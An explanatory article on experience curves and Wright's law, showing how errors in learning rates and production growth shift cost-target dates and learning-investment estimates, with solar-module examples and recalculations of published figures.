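# How errors in learning rates affect cost-target dates, and how to put error ranges on experience-curve forecasts

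## What is an experience curve, and how is a date read from it?

An experience curve relates the cost of making one unit of a product to the total number made so far. For many manufactured goods, including aircraft, memory chips and solar panels, unit cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time that total doubles. This relation is also called Wright's law, after the aircraft engineer who published it in 1936. Planners extend the curve past the last data point to estimate when a technology will become cheap enough to compete.

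### From aircraft labour to whole industries

T. P. Wright was director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, an American aircraft maker. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, dates the start of Wright's cost studies to 1922. Mass production had lowered the price of cars, and Wright wanted to know whether it would do the same for aeroplanes. His graphs, as Mishina describes them in *Learning by New Experiences*, plotted cost, or one of its components, against the aeroplane's number in the production sequence. The points made a curve that fell steeply and then flattened, which became a straight line on logarithmic axes. The data were limited, with fewer than 150 aircraft in one series and fewer than 40 in another.

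The aircraft industry came to assume that the direct labour needed per plane falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles. In *Profit from the Learning Curve*, Hirschmann (1964) explained to a general business audience that the eighth plane takes only 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. Wartime records from Boeing's main Seattle plant show that it needed 142,837 hours of direct labour for each of the first five production-version B-17 bombers it delivered in September 1941, and 15,316 hours per bomber by August 1944. Mishina's simplest fit to those records gives a 27.9% fall in hours per bomber for each doubling of cumulative output.

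Wright's explanation was that workers became more proficient, fewer changes interrupted them, set-up time was spread over more units, and better tooling allowed less skilled people to do the job. Mishina points out that this list closely matches Adam Smith's reasons why a large pin factory outproduces a small one, which concern scale, not experience. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright deliberately avoided calling the result a learning curve. The word "learning" stuck anyway, but it is best read as a label for the curve rather than an explanation of it.

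In the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, extended the idea beyond factory labour. Its founder, Bruce Henderson, recalled in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that military contracts had long assumed labour hours would fall by 10 to 15% per doubling, but that people thought the effect applied only to direct labour. In 1966 the firm compared semiconductor prices with the whole industry's accumulated output and found that, for one group of products, inflation-adjusted prices had fallen steadily by about 25% per doubling. The consultants took this as a pattern in total cost, including research, sales, advertising and overhead, and named it the "experience curve" to distinguish it from the older labour curve.

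Costs don't always fall as output accumulates, so Henderson went too far in thinking the effect was present in any business and any industry. *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (2000), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reproduces a survey of 108 manufacturing cases. Costs typically fell 18% with each doubling of cumulative output, but the results varied widely, and in the most extreme cases costs rose.

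### The formula

Cumulative production, written x, means all units made up to a given time. If unit cost was c0 when cumulative production stood at x0, the experience curve gives the cost at any other level as

c = c0 (x/x0)^(−b)

The exponent b is called the experience exponent. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), a fraction known as the progress ratio. The learning rate is the percentage by which each doubling reduces the cost, or one minus the progress ratio. An "80% curve" in the older literature has a progress ratio of 80%, so its learning rate is 20%.

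The IEA's curve for solar modules, for example, covers world sales from 1976 to 1992. Its exponent is 0.29, so the progress ratio is 2^(−0.29), or 0.82, and the learning rate is 18%. The curve starts at $32 per watt of capacity, in 1992 dollars, when cumulative sales were one megawatt. By 1992, cumulative sales had reached 340 megawatts, a little over eight doublings. The formula gives 32 × 340^(−0.29), or $5.90 per watt, which is the price the IEA reports for that year.

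Taking logarithms of both sides shows why the curve plots as a straight line:

log c = log c0 − b (log x − log x0)

This is the equation of a line with slope −b. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so every doubling moves the same distance to the right along the line and the same distance down. Going from 1 to 2 megawatts cuts the solar price by 18%, and so does going from 100 to 200, although the second step takes a hundred times as many panels. Young technologies can therefore get cheaper very fast. The IEA estimates that one more doubling for conventional coal plants might take about 1,000 gigawatts of new capacity, and the effect nearly disappears in a stable market.

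Published curves can be hard to compare because they don't all measure the same cost. Wright plotted the average cost of all aircraft built so far, whereas J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War data, plotted the cost of the latest unit, as most energy studies now try to do. If the average cost falls with exponent b, the cost of the latest unit soon approaches 1 − b times the average, so the two curves give the same learning rate but different cost levels.

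The other problem is that records rarely go back to the first unit. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) studied 51 products and filled the gap by assuming that output had always grown at its later average rate. Earlier production then equals the first recorded year's output divided by the growth rate, so growth of 10% a year implies ten years' worth of earlier output. This correction matters little for fast-growing products, but it can make up most of the estimated cumulative production of slow-growing ones. Milk, for which a measure of performance stands in for cost, has an exponent of 2.59, or a learning rate above 80%, but that improvement is spread over roughly a century because cumulative milk production grows by only about 0.7% a year and takes that long to double.

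### Prices in place of costs

The solar figures above, like those behind most published experience curves, are prices, because companies seldom disclose their production costs. The usual defence of using prices comes from Henderson, in a 1974 instalment of *The Experience Curve—Reviewed* in the firm's Perspectives series. He argued that prices must run roughly parallel to costs over time, since margins would otherwise widen for ever or turn negative. If producers earn a steady return, the price line on logarithmic axes sits above the cost line but has the same slope.

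Over shorter periods, prices can diverge widely from costs. The IEA, following the Boston Consulting Group, describes a cycle in which the first producer sells below cost to open up a market, then holds its price up while its costs fall. High prices attract rivals, who start with higher costs but soon reduce them. Eventually one producer cuts prices, and for a while prices fall much faster than costs, typically by around 40% per doubling of cumulative production. After this shakeout, prices and costs fall at the same rate again.

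Prices of crystalline-silicon solar modules between 1976 and 1996 fit this description fairly well. They fell by 16% per doubling at first, then by 47% during a short shakeout, then by 21%. Brazilian ethanol prices fell by 10%, 53% and 22% per doubling in the same three phases, and by an average of 20% over the whole period. A forecaster who had only the shakeout years of the ethanol record would have predicted unrealistically low fuel prices, and one who had only the early years would have dismissed the technology. Using a record that spans a full cycle removes much of the problem, but not all of it. Manufacturing methods for solar modules also changed in those years, and the IEA warns against treating a bend in a price curve as evidence of how costs changed.

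### Time in place of production

A simpler way to forecast leaves production out. The exponential time trend assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, whatever anyone produces:

c(t) = c(0) e^(−μt)

Here t is time in years and μ is the annual rate of decline in logarithmic terms. Lafond and colleagues call this Moore's law, extending the name from the trend in computer chips.

The two models look like rival accounts of progress, one driven by production and the other by the calendar. In practice their forecasts are often hard to tell apart, for a reason that Lafond and colleagues trace to a 1979 paper by D. Sahal. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate r, so that x = x0 e^(rt). Put that into the experience curve:

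c = c0 (e^(rt))^(−b) = c0 e^(−brt)

If cumulative production grows exponentially at an annual rate r, cost falls exponentially at an annual rate μ = b × r, where b is the experience exponent. This result is known as Sahal's identity.

Solar modules fit this relationship almost exactly. From 41 years of data, Lafond and colleagues estimate an exponent of 0.380 and growth in cumulative production of 0.318 a year. The product is 0.121, and their directly measured price decline is also 0.121 a year. In ordinary percentages, a learning rate of 23% and cumulative production growth of 37% a year give a price that falls by about 11% a year.

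Other technologies in the same dataset fit less closely. The table applies the identity to five of them. Its last column gives the standard deviation of yearly growth in cumulative production, which measures how unsteady that growth was.

| Technology | Exponent b | Growth r | b × r | Decline measured directly | Unsteadiness of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.380 | 0.318 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.133 |
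| Transistors | 0.849 | 0.582 | 0.494 | 0.498 | 0.122 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.680 | 0.634 | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.133 |
| Laser diodes | 0.270 | 0.824 | 0.222 | 0.293 | 0.633 |
| Wind turbines | 0.071 | 0.357 | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.337 |

The identity holds only when growth is steady, and the two technologies that match it poorly are the ones whose growth varied most. Steady growth is more common, partly because a running total smooths out year-to-year changes.

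The solar result is not evidence that production caused the price to fall. If production grew at a perfectly steady rate, the method that Lafond and colleagues use to estimate b would return the annual decline divided by the growth rate, whatever caused the decline, and the data could not be used to distinguish an experience curve from a time trend. For a forecast in which production keeps growing as before, the time trend is just as good and needs less data. A planner who wants to know what would happen if a government doubled the pace of building needs the experience curve, and the answer is valid only if production drives cost.

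### From the curve to a date

The crossing date is the date when the projected cost first reaches a chosen target. Calculating it from past prices takes five steps, and nearly all of them can introduce error.

1. **Fit a slope.** The analyst plots past costs against cumulative production on logarithmic axes and estimates b. Scatter in the data, a short record, an unfinished price cycle or missing early production can all push the estimate off.
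2. **Choose a target.** This is usually the price of whatever the new technology has to beat. The IEA set it at $0.50 per watt for solar modules competing with central power stations, and held it constant. Real competitors get cheaper or dearer in the meantime.
3. **Find the production required.** Turning the formula round gives x* = x0 (c0/c*)^(1/b), where c* is the target and x* the cumulative production at which cost reaches it. This is pure arithmetic, but it passes on any error in b. It also matters whether the starting cost c0 lies on the curve or belongs to an unusually cheap or expensive year.
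4. **Assume a growth path for production.** Nothing in the curve supplies one. It depends on demand, on policy and on how fast factories can expand.
5. **Read off the year.** With steady growth at rate r, the wait is ln(x*/x0)/r years.

After updating its solar data to 1997, the IEA used a learning rate of 20% and found that modules would reach the target price at about 200 gigawatts of cumulative production. That volume determines the learning investment, which is the total spent above the target price before modules reach it. The date also depends on the growth rate. The IEA put it at around 2025 if growth continued at the historical 15% a year, and at 2015 if growth was twice as fast.

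The gap may well be wider than the one between those two dates. Cumulative production has to grow almost 590-fold to get from 340 megawatts in 1992 to 200 gigawatts. At 30% growth a year, that takes about 24 years, until 2016, which is close to the IEA's figure. At 15%, it takes about 46 years, until the late 2030s. The learning rate is the same in both cases, so the two-decade difference comes entirely from the growth rate used in step 4.

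For steady growth, steps 3 and 5 collapse into one expression for the wait:

t = ln(c0/c*) / (b × r)

With the solar values of Lafond and colleagues, the price halves when cumulative production has grown 6.2-fold, which takes 5.7 years at their growth rate. Even if b and r are exactly right, the price could halve earlier or later, because a silicon shortage or a price war can keep it above or below the curve for years. A forecaster using the time trend would divide ln 2 by 0.121 and also get 5.7 years. This skips step 4, but the 0.121 comes from a period when cumulative production grew by 37% a year. For a technology that follows an experience curve, the answer holds only if that growth continues.

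## Why does a small change in the learning rate move the target date by years?

For cost to fall from c0 to a target c*, the experience curve requires cumulative production to grow from x0 to x*, where (x*/x0)^b = c0/c*. Raising both sides to the power 1/b leaves

x*/x0 = (c0/c*)^(1/b)

The required volume depends on the cost ratio raised to the power 1/b, where b is the experience exponent. As the learning rate rises from 15% to 25%, b rises from about 0.23 to 0.42, so 1/b falls from about 4.3 to 2.4. This uncertainty in the power gives a very wide range of volumes.

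### How much more an industry has to make

Suppose cost must fall by 75%, so c0/c* is 4. With a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.322 and 1/b is 3.11. Cumulative production must then reach 4^3.11, or 74, times today's total. With a learning rate of 15% the multiple is about 370, and with 25% it is about 28. If the rate could be anywhere from 15 to 25%, the required cumulative production is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 13.

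A 75% fall in cost takes 4.8 doublings of cumulative production at a learning rate of 25%, 6.2 at 20% and 8.5 at 15%. Each doubling requires as much production as the industry's entire history up to that point, so the extra doublings needed at 15% rather than 25% account for nearly all of the volume.

In this example, an error of only one percentage point in the learning rate changes the required volume by about 20% to 30%. Lowering the rate from 20% to 19% raises the multiple from 74 to 96, and raising it to 21% cuts the multiple to 59. Published studies of the same technology disagree by well over one percentage point.

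The effect also grows with the distance to the target. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

ln(x*/x0) = ln(c0/c*) / b

so a 1% error in b changes the logarithm of the required multiple by about 1%. The multiple itself changes by roughly ln(x*/x0) per cent, which is 4.3% when the multiple is 74. If cost only had to halve, the volumes at learning rates of 15% and 25% would differ by a factor of 3.6. For a 90% fall they would differ by a factor of about 70.

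### From volumes to years

The number of years needed to produce a given volume depends on how annual output changes. The table shows the 75% example for three production paths. In the first year of all three, the industry makes a quarter of today's cumulative total. On the first path, cumulative production keeps growing by 25% a year. On the second, annual output rises each year by a fifth of the first year's output. On the third, annual output stays constant.

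| Learning rate | Cumulative production needed, as a multiple of today's | Years if the total grows 25% a year | Years if output rises by a fixed amount | Years if output stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 370 | 26.5 | 117 | 1,470 |
| 20% | 74 | 19.3 | 50 | 290 |
| 25% | 28 | 15.0 | 29 | 110 |

With steady exponential growth, the wait is proportional to the logarithm of the required multiple. Taking the logarithm undoes the power in the crossing formula, so the wait is proportional to 1/b. The exponent b is 1.77 times as large at a 25% learning rate as at 15%, so the wait at 15% is 1.77 times as long as at 25%. A thirteenfold uncertainty in volume therefore becomes less than a twofold uncertainty in time.

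Stating the forecast as a date doesn't remove the error in the required volume. If cumulative production grows by 25% a year, it doubles every 3.1 years, so an industry that turns out to need twice the volume reaches its target only 3.1 years late. But it needs enormous factories to do so. At a learning rate of 25%, annual output in the year the industry reaches the target is about 23 times the first year's, compared with about 300 times at a learning rate of 15%. The forecast date looks fairly stable because the forecaster has assumed that producers will build, and customers will buy, as much as the curve requires.

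If output stays flat, the wait is proportional to the extra volume needed, so the whole error in volume passes into the date. The 1,470-year wait is useful as a limiting case, not as a planning date. Once a technology's market stops growing, its experience curve brings almost no further cost reduction, whether the learning rate is 15% or 20%. If output rises by a fixed amount each year, the effect falls in between. Cumulative production then grows roughly with the square of time, so the wait grows roughly with the square root of the volume, and the target dates for the highest and lowest learning rates are 88 years apart.

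Even under steady growth, the range of target dates is lopsided. Compared with a learning rate of 20%, a rate five points lower delays the target by 7.2 years, while a rate five points higher brings it forward by only 4.3. Because the wait is calculated by dividing by b, lowering b lengthens the wait more than raising it by the same amount shortens it. At a learning rate of 10%, the wait would be 41 years. A symmetric range such as "19 years, give or take five" therefore leaves too little room for late dates.

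The growth rate affects the wait in the same way as the exponent, because the formula divides by their product. With a learning rate of 20%, the target is 23.6 years away if cumulative production grows by 20% a year instead of 25%, and 16.4 years away if it grows by 30%. Both errors can also move the date in the same direction. A learning rate of 15% with 20% growth gives 32 years, and a learning rate of 25% with 30% growth gives 13. Studies that test only the learning rate leave out a source of error of similar size.

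### When the experience curve and the time trend disagree

With the fitted values of Lafond and colleagues, both models give 5.7 years for a halving of solar module prices, but they agree only if cumulative production keeps growing at its past logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year. If growth drops to 0.15, or about 16% a year, the experience curve puts the halving 12.2 years away (0.693 / (0.380 × 0.15)). The time trend still gives 5.7 years because it doesn't include production. A 75% fall is two halvings, so the two models would disagree by about 13 years for that target.

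Lafond and colleagues extended solar's past growth into the future only to compare the models, and they noted that most studies of solar deployment projected slower growth. Growth is now slowing. SolarPower Europe, the industry's European trade association, forecasts in its *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026) that the world will install 612 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2026, 8% less than the record 664 gigawatts of 2025. According to the association, this would be the first contraction in over 20 years. The main cause is China, where it expects installations to fall by 24%. Developers there had rushed to finish projects before June 2025, when China stopped guaranteeing tariffs to new solar projects.

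Sources disagree on whether this is the first fall in two decades. According to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), written by the analysis firm GlobalData, it is the first since 2018. The more recent forecasts are also lower. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA expects 547 gigawatts in 2026, down 14% from its figure for 2025. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 gigawatts, down from the 649 it forecast in August.

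The experience curve depends on cumulative production, so a fall in annual installations doesn't stop or reverse it. Installed capacity is a reasonable stand-in for cumulative production, although it misses modules that are in warehouses or have been scrapped. The world had 2.9 terawatts of solar at the end of 2025, so adding 612 gigawatts still raises the total by 21%. That is slower than the growth of about 30% in 2025, and SolarPower Europe expects growth of only about 15% in 2030. In its middle scenario, annual installations recover to 689 gigawatts in 2027 and 864 in 2030, but this increase of around 60 gigawatts a year is much closer to the middle path in the table above than to exponential growth.

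Between 2025 and 2030, the choice between the experience curve and the time trend affects the price forecast more than the choice between the association's low and high scenarios. In the middle scenario, total capacity reaches 6.6 terawatts in 2030, and the experience curve, with an exponent of 0.380, gives a module price 27% lower than in 2025. The fall is 23% in the low scenario of 5.8 terawatts and 31% in the high scenario of 7.6 terawatts. The time trend, fitted to the same price history, gives a fall of 45%.

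The growth figure needs checking before it is used in a formula. The outlook's text gives compound growth in total capacity as 13% a year, but growing from 2.9 to 6.6 terawatts in five years takes 18%. Using 13% instead of 18% moves the next halving of the price from 11 years away to 15.

The IEA's forecast is close to the flat-output case. The agency expects 3.6 terawatts of new solar between 2026 and 2031, or about 600 gigawatts a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). The next halving of the price needs about 18 terawatts in total, which would take 25 years if installations stayed at 600 gigawatts a year. Øvrebø reports that the IEA expects some growth, with 632 gigawatts installed in 2030, so 25 years is probably too long. The learning rate is the same as in the 5.7-year forecast, so the entire difference comes from production.

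There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these longer waits. First, forecasts of solar production have a poor record. In its 2021 edition, SolarPower Europe expected the world to install 266 gigawatts in 2025, 40% of what it did install, and the association has revised its five-year outlook down instead of up only in its last two editions. Second, the experience curve may be the wrong model for a slowdown. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. If solar behaves the same way, slower building will do little to slow the fall in price. A few years of slower growth would help to test this, although a price war or a shortage of materials could easily make the result hard to interpret.

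### A published table of targets, recalculated

Many studies test a forecast by raising and lowering the progress ratio slightly, and the result depends on which point of the experience curve stays fixed. For example, in *Accuracy of Progress Ratios Determined From Experience Curves*, van Sark, Alsema and colleagues (2008) estimated a progress ratio of 0.794, or a learning rate of 20.6%, from the prices of crystalline-silicon modules between 1976 and 2006. They then calculated the cumulative capacity needed to meet the European Photovoltaic Technology Platform's module price targets for 2013, 2020 and 2030. They started from 2006, when cumulative capacity was 8.07 gigawatts and the price was $2.28 per watt.

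For the 2013 target of €1.0 per watt ($1.25 at their exchange rate), they found that cumulative capacity had to reach 49 gigawatts, which required growth of 29% a year. Raising the progress ratio to 0.818 increased the required capacity to 241 gigawatts and the growth rate to 62% a year, which they concluded was unrealistically high. That fivefold increase in capacity is much too large for a change of 2.4 percentage points in the learning rate.

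The formula printed in the paper is the crossing formula above, with 2006 as the starting point. With a progress ratio of 0.818, b is 0.290 and 1/b is 3.45. The price has to fall by a factor of 1.82, and 1.82 raised to the power 3.45 is 7.9. Multiplying by 8.07 gigawatts gives about 63 gigawatts, not 241. The last column below shows the same recalculation for other targets, and its figures do not appear in the paper.

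| Target price per watt | Capacity at 0.794, as published (GW) | Capacity at 0.818, as published (GW) | Capacity at 0.818, recalculated from the 2006 price (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.0 in 2013 | 49 | 241 | 63 |
| €0.75 in 2020 | 117 | 650 | 171 |
| €0.4 in 2030 | 774 | 5,707 | 1,500 |
| €0.3 in 2030 | 1,841 | 15,421 | 4,040 |

Rotating the line about a different point does reproduce the published figures. Extending the original line back to a cumulative capacity of one megawatt gives a price of about $45 per watt. A new line drawn from that point with a progress ratio of 0.818 crosses the target price at about 240 gigawatts, which matches the table. So van Sark and colleagues probably changed the slope and kept the first-megawatt price fixed.

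The problem is that the new line overstates the 2006 price. There are 13 doublings between one megawatt and 8.07 gigawatts, and over that many doublings a slightly flatter slope leaves the line well above where it was. It passes through $3.36 per watt in 2006, when the price in the data was $2.28, so the forecast starts from a module price that is 47% too high. At a progress ratio of 0.818, cumulative production has to reach 3.8 times its 2006 level before the line falls to the actual 2006 price, which is why every published figure in the third column is about 3.8 times the recalculated one.

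Fixing the 2006 price also narrows the range of capacities needed to reach the €1.0 target. The published capacities run from 14 gigawatts, at a progress ratio of 0.771, to 241 gigawatts, at 0.818. Recalculated from 2006, they run from 40 to 63 gigawatts. Reaching them by 2013 would require growth of about 26 to 34% a year, compared with 8 to 62% for the published capacities.

This changes the paper's conclusion about the €1.0 target. Van Sark and colleagues judged growth rates against the 30 to 40% a year that the industry had achieved over the previous five to ten years. At a progress ratio of 0.818, the recalculated requirement of 34% is within that range. The tougher target for 2013, €0.8 per watt, would still have needed growth of about 50% a year, so their doubts about that target still hold. The distant targets also remain sensitive to the progress ratio. Reaching €0.3 by 2030 takes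 more than twice as much capacity at 0.818 as at 0.794, whereas reaching €1.0 takes only about 30% more.

The table also has a smaller error: it lists the increase in the progress ratio from 0.794 to 0.818 as 5%, when it is 3%. A 5% increase would give a ratio of 0.834, and reaching the €1.0 target would then take about 79 gigawatts, still only a third of the published figure.

If learning slows from now on, the forecast line should pivot at the latest price, because a future slowdown can't change what modules cost today. Uncertainty about the past slope is slightly different, because a line fitted by least squares pivots around the middle of its data. No reasonable fit pivots around the first megawatt, so the line's slope and starting level are correlated, and a forecaster who changes one has to change the other to match.

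The latest price can also be a poor starting point for a forecast. Module prices rose between 2004 and 2006 because purified silicon was scarce, so $2.28 may have been above the industry's underlying trend. The crossing formula raises the cost ratio to the power 1/b, so any error in the starting cost is raised to that power too. If the underlying price in 2006 was 10% lower, the capacity needed for the €1.0 target at a progress ratio of 0.794 drops from 49 to 36 gigawatts. Moving the progress ratio to 0.818 has a proportionally similar effect.

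## How much does the cost of reaching the target change?

Until the price of a technology falls to its target, somebody pays extra for every unit. On a chart with ordinary axes, the total extra, or learning investment, is the area between the experience curve and the target price, from today's cumulative production x0 to the crossing point x*:

learning investment = ∫ (c(x) − c*) dx, from x0 to x*

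Integrating the experience curve c(x) on its own gives total spending on all the units made along the way:

total spending = (c*x* − c0x0) / (1 − b)

Subtracting what the same units would have cost at the target price leaves the excess:

learning investment = (c*x* − c0x0) / (1 − b) − c*(x* − x0)

Both results hold for learning rates below 50%, the rate at which b reaches 1.

For the same 75% cost fall, we measure money in units of today's cost times today's cumulative production. At a learning rate of 20%, cumulative production has to reach 74 times today's, so c*x* is 18.5. Total spending is 17.5/0.678, or about 26. The same output would cost 18.3 at the target price, so the learning investment is the difference, 7.6.

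| Learning rate | Total spending | Same units at the target price | Learning investment | Average excess per unit, as a share of today's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 119 | 92 | 27 | 7% |
| 20% | 26 | 18 | 7.6 | 10% |
| 25% | 10 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 13% |

The learning investment varies by a factor of nearly 8 across these rates, compared with 13 for the required volume. The investment varies less because a technology with a low learning rate needs far more units, but most of them are priced not far above the target.

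Programmes also spend the money later than most charts suggest. The IEA draws the learning investment on logarithmic axes as a shaded triangle that is widest at the start. But at a 20% learning rate, the first doubling of production adds 0.6 units to the investment and the fifth adds 1.8, because the fifth covers sixteen times as many products. After four doublings, the price is 59% lower, but a programme can still have about 40% of the learning investment left to spend.

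### Excess cost, total spending and subsidy

Governments usually pay only part of the learning investment. In Germany in the 1990s, according to the IEA, wind turbine buyers had made learning investments of 810 million Deutschmarks since the start of a federal support programme, measured against a target of 1,600 marks per kilowatt. The programme's turbine subsidies covered about 260 million of this, and utilities, private investors and electricity customers covered the rest. From 1984 to 1998, learning investments were only 12% of all spending on turbines.

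Japan's rooftop solar programme shows how the subsidy can change while the learning investment stays the same. The IEA projected that the programme would need $1.5 billion of subsidy by 2007, when it expected system prices to reach $3 per watt and households to start buying without help. Learning investments over the same period would be higher, at $8.7 billion, because the IEA measured them against $1.10 per watt, the price at which solar could compete with central power stations. If households were willing to buy at $5 per watt, the subsidy would fall to $700 million, but the learning investment would stay the same because households would pay more of it themselves.

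*Learning from the Sun* (Schaeffer, Alsema and colleagues, 2004) calculates learning investment as the excess over the target price, but elsewhere defines it as the total support spent on stimulating the market. The two sums are equal only if public support covers the whole excess.

Total spending can make a programme look far more expensive than it is. Nemet (2005), in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*, tested the American solar industry's goal of modules at $1.00 per watt by 2050. He used an engineering model, in which cost depends on things like module efficiency, wafer thickness and factory size. Reaching the goal meant installing 1.3 terawatts at a cost of $1.5 trillion. But 1.3 terawatts would cost $1.3 trillion even at the target price, so the learning investment is only about $0.2 trillion. (Both totals are rounded, so the difference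 could easily be half as large again, or half as small.)

### Why the middle estimate is too low

Suppose a planner thinks learning rates of 15%, 20% and 25% are equally likely. The middle rate gives a learning investment of 7.6. The average of the three learning investments is 12.8, which is 69% higher.

This is because the errors don't cancel. A learning rate five points lower than expected raises the learning investment by almost 20, while a rate five points higher reduces it by only 4. The learning investment is a convex function of the learning rate, falling steeply at low rates and flattening out at high ones, so the average investment across the possible rates is higher than the investment at the average rate. The convexity comes from the power 1/b in the crossing formula.

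To reproduce the expected cost with a single learning rate, a planner would have to use about 17.6%, even though the average rate is 20%. Even that rate wouldn't give a typical outcome. A budget of 7.6 is enough in two of the three cases and falls short by about 20 in the other.

Even an unlikely low learning rate can greatly raise the expected learning investment. At a learning rate of 10%, the learning investment is about 409. If that rate has a 5% chance and the original three rates share the other 95% equally, the expected learning investment rises from 12.8 to 33. It can be infinite if the planner allows for rates down to zero, as many standard probability distributions do.

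No funder would spend an infinite amount, because one who sees that costs are barely falling can stop, which limits the loss. *Buying down the Cost of Direct Air Capture* (2021) applies this reasoning to machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It proposes a relatively cheap early effort to find out whether their costs can fall as solar's did or will stay high, like those of nuclear power. The expected learning investment is therefore the expected cost of committing to reach the target whatever happens, and most programmes don't make that commitment.

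### What the solar estimates assume

Van der Zwaan and Rabl (2004), in *The learning potential of photovoltaics*, describe the gap as what the required production will cost minus what it would cost at a competitive price, which equals the learning investment. Van Sark and colleagues report that Van der Zwaan and Rabl's estimate for complete solar systems is $211 billion at a progress ratio of 0.80 and about a third of that at 0.75. The table lists this estimate with two others, with progress ratios converted to learning rates.

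| Source | What it prices | Target per watt | Learning investment, by learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Modules, from 1997 | $0.50 | $120 billion at 18%, $60 billion at 20%, $40 billion at 22% |
| Van der Zwaan and Rabl | Complete systems | $1.00 | $211 billion at 20%, about $70 billion at 25% |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Complete systems, from 2002 | €0.70 | €5,193 billion at 15%, €634 billion at 20%, €193 billion at 25% |
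| Schaeffer and colleagues | Complete systems, from 2002 | €0.93 | €319 billion at 20%, €116 billion at 25% |

The three sources' estimates for a 20% learning rate differ by a factor of ten, which is more than the effect of moving from 20% to 25% in any row. Much of the gap arises because the sources price different things. Schaeffer and colleagues start from a complete system at €6 per watt, including the inverter, mounting and installation, while the IEA counts only modules, which cost roughly half as much per watt.

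The target price accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates for complete systems. With the starting values of Schaeffer and colleagues, a 20% learning rate and a target of €1.00, the integral gives about €270 billion. Schaeffer and colleagues treat euros and dollars as roughly equal, so this result is much closer to the $211 billion estimate than to the €634 billion one.

Convexity also has a much stronger effect when the price has further to fall. The system price has to fall by 88% to reach €0.70. The average learning investment across learning rates of 15%, 20% and 25% is about €2,000 billion, more than three times the figure at 20%. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that solar is unlikely ever to reach this target if the learning rate drops below 20%, because the quantities of solar power needed would become absurd. At 15%, annual solar generation would have to reach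 275% of the world's electricity production at the time.

The IEA acknowledges that its estimates are uncertain and says the data to 1997 fit all three of its learning rates. It says extrapolating over more than two orders of magnitude of production adds to the uncertainty, which it expects further experience to resolve. However, the published figures for its central case don't match each other. For distant targets, the learning investment is roughly b/(1 − b) times c*x*, the crossing volume valued at the target price. This gives $42 billion for the IEA's crossing at 150 gigawatts and $120 billion for its crossing at 600 gigawatts, both close to the published figures. For the central crossing at 200 gigawatts, it gives $47 billion, not the published $60 billion. If all three lines start from the same 1997 price, the central one should cross at about 280 gigawatts, which fits a learning investment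 of around $60 billion. So the $60 billion is probably right and the 200 gigawatts too low.

### Starting price, target price and discounting

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the 75% example. The last row discounts future spending at 5% a year, with cumulative production growing by 25% a year.

| Assumption | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 27 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 12.8 |
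| Starting price 10% higher | 41 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| Target price 10% lower | 39 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 17.6 |
| Discounted at 5% a year | 12 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

At a 20% learning rate, a starting price 10% higher raises the learning investment by 38%. This assumes that the whole curve shifts upwards, so a brief price spike would add much less. The curve's starting point can be hard to identify, especially when a technology is changing. The IEA gives the example of German solar heating for swimming pools, where cheap absorbers were replacing more expensive collectors in 1982. A forecaster who fitted a standard 18% learning rate to all the installations so far would have put the remaining learning investment at 100 to 200 million marks. Giving weight to the new absorbers would have cut this to between 6 and 10 million. The actual figure was about 9 million, so the larger estimate could have ended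 a programme that was about to succeed.

Errors in the target price are just as much of a problem, and their proportional effect is largest when the technology's price is already close to the target. German wind turbines cost 1,700 marks per kilowatt in 1998. Lowering the target by 9%, from 1,600 to 1,450 marks, raised the IEA's estimate of learning investments up to that year from 810 million to 1,230 million marks. These figures exclude the spending still needed to reach the target.

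Raising the target reduces the learning investment. Schaeffer and colleagues raised their target from €0.70 to €0.93 to allow for the environmental damage that solar power avoids, which halved the learning investment at a 20% learning rate. Van der Zwaan and Rabl think avoiding this damage could justify a considerable share of the cost gap, but probably not all of it.

A single target also leaves out buyers who will pay more. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that households around Palermo, with strong sun and expensive electricity, would break even at about €4 per watt. At a 20% learning rate, reaching that price by selling to them first would require a learning investment of about €5 billion. But global capacity would have to grow by roughly 6 gigawatts, and they estimated the potential of the whole southern Italian household market at about 4 gigawatts. High-value markets can substantially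 reduce the learning investment, but their size limits the reduction.

In Nemet's scenarios, an experience curve with the historical learning rate of 23% and 11% annual growth reaches $1.00 per watt in 2027. With a rate of 10%, taken from more recent trends, it reaches that price in 2076, after 49 more years of growth that would multiply production about 170-fold. The result also depends heavily on the target. Some analysts thought modules would have to cost only $0.10 per watt, to leave room for the cost of storage and transmission. At the 23% rate, the experience curve reaches that price in 2086. In Nemet's engineering model, crystalline silicon modules never reach it, however much is spent on them, and their cost falls only to $0.63 per watt even with 30 terawatts installed by 2050.

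Discounting makes slow learning look less expensive, because the extra spending comes late. In the example, it cuts the learning investment by 54% at a 15% learning rate and by 29% at a 25% rate. The average investment is still 41% above the middle estimate, so the convexity remains. Published estimates also still differ after discounting. *Interim monitoring of cost dynamics for publicly supported energy technologies* (2009) found that the discounted social cost of subsidies for solar and wind varied by more than a factor of ten, depending on the years used to fit the curve.

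### Can later savings repay the investment?

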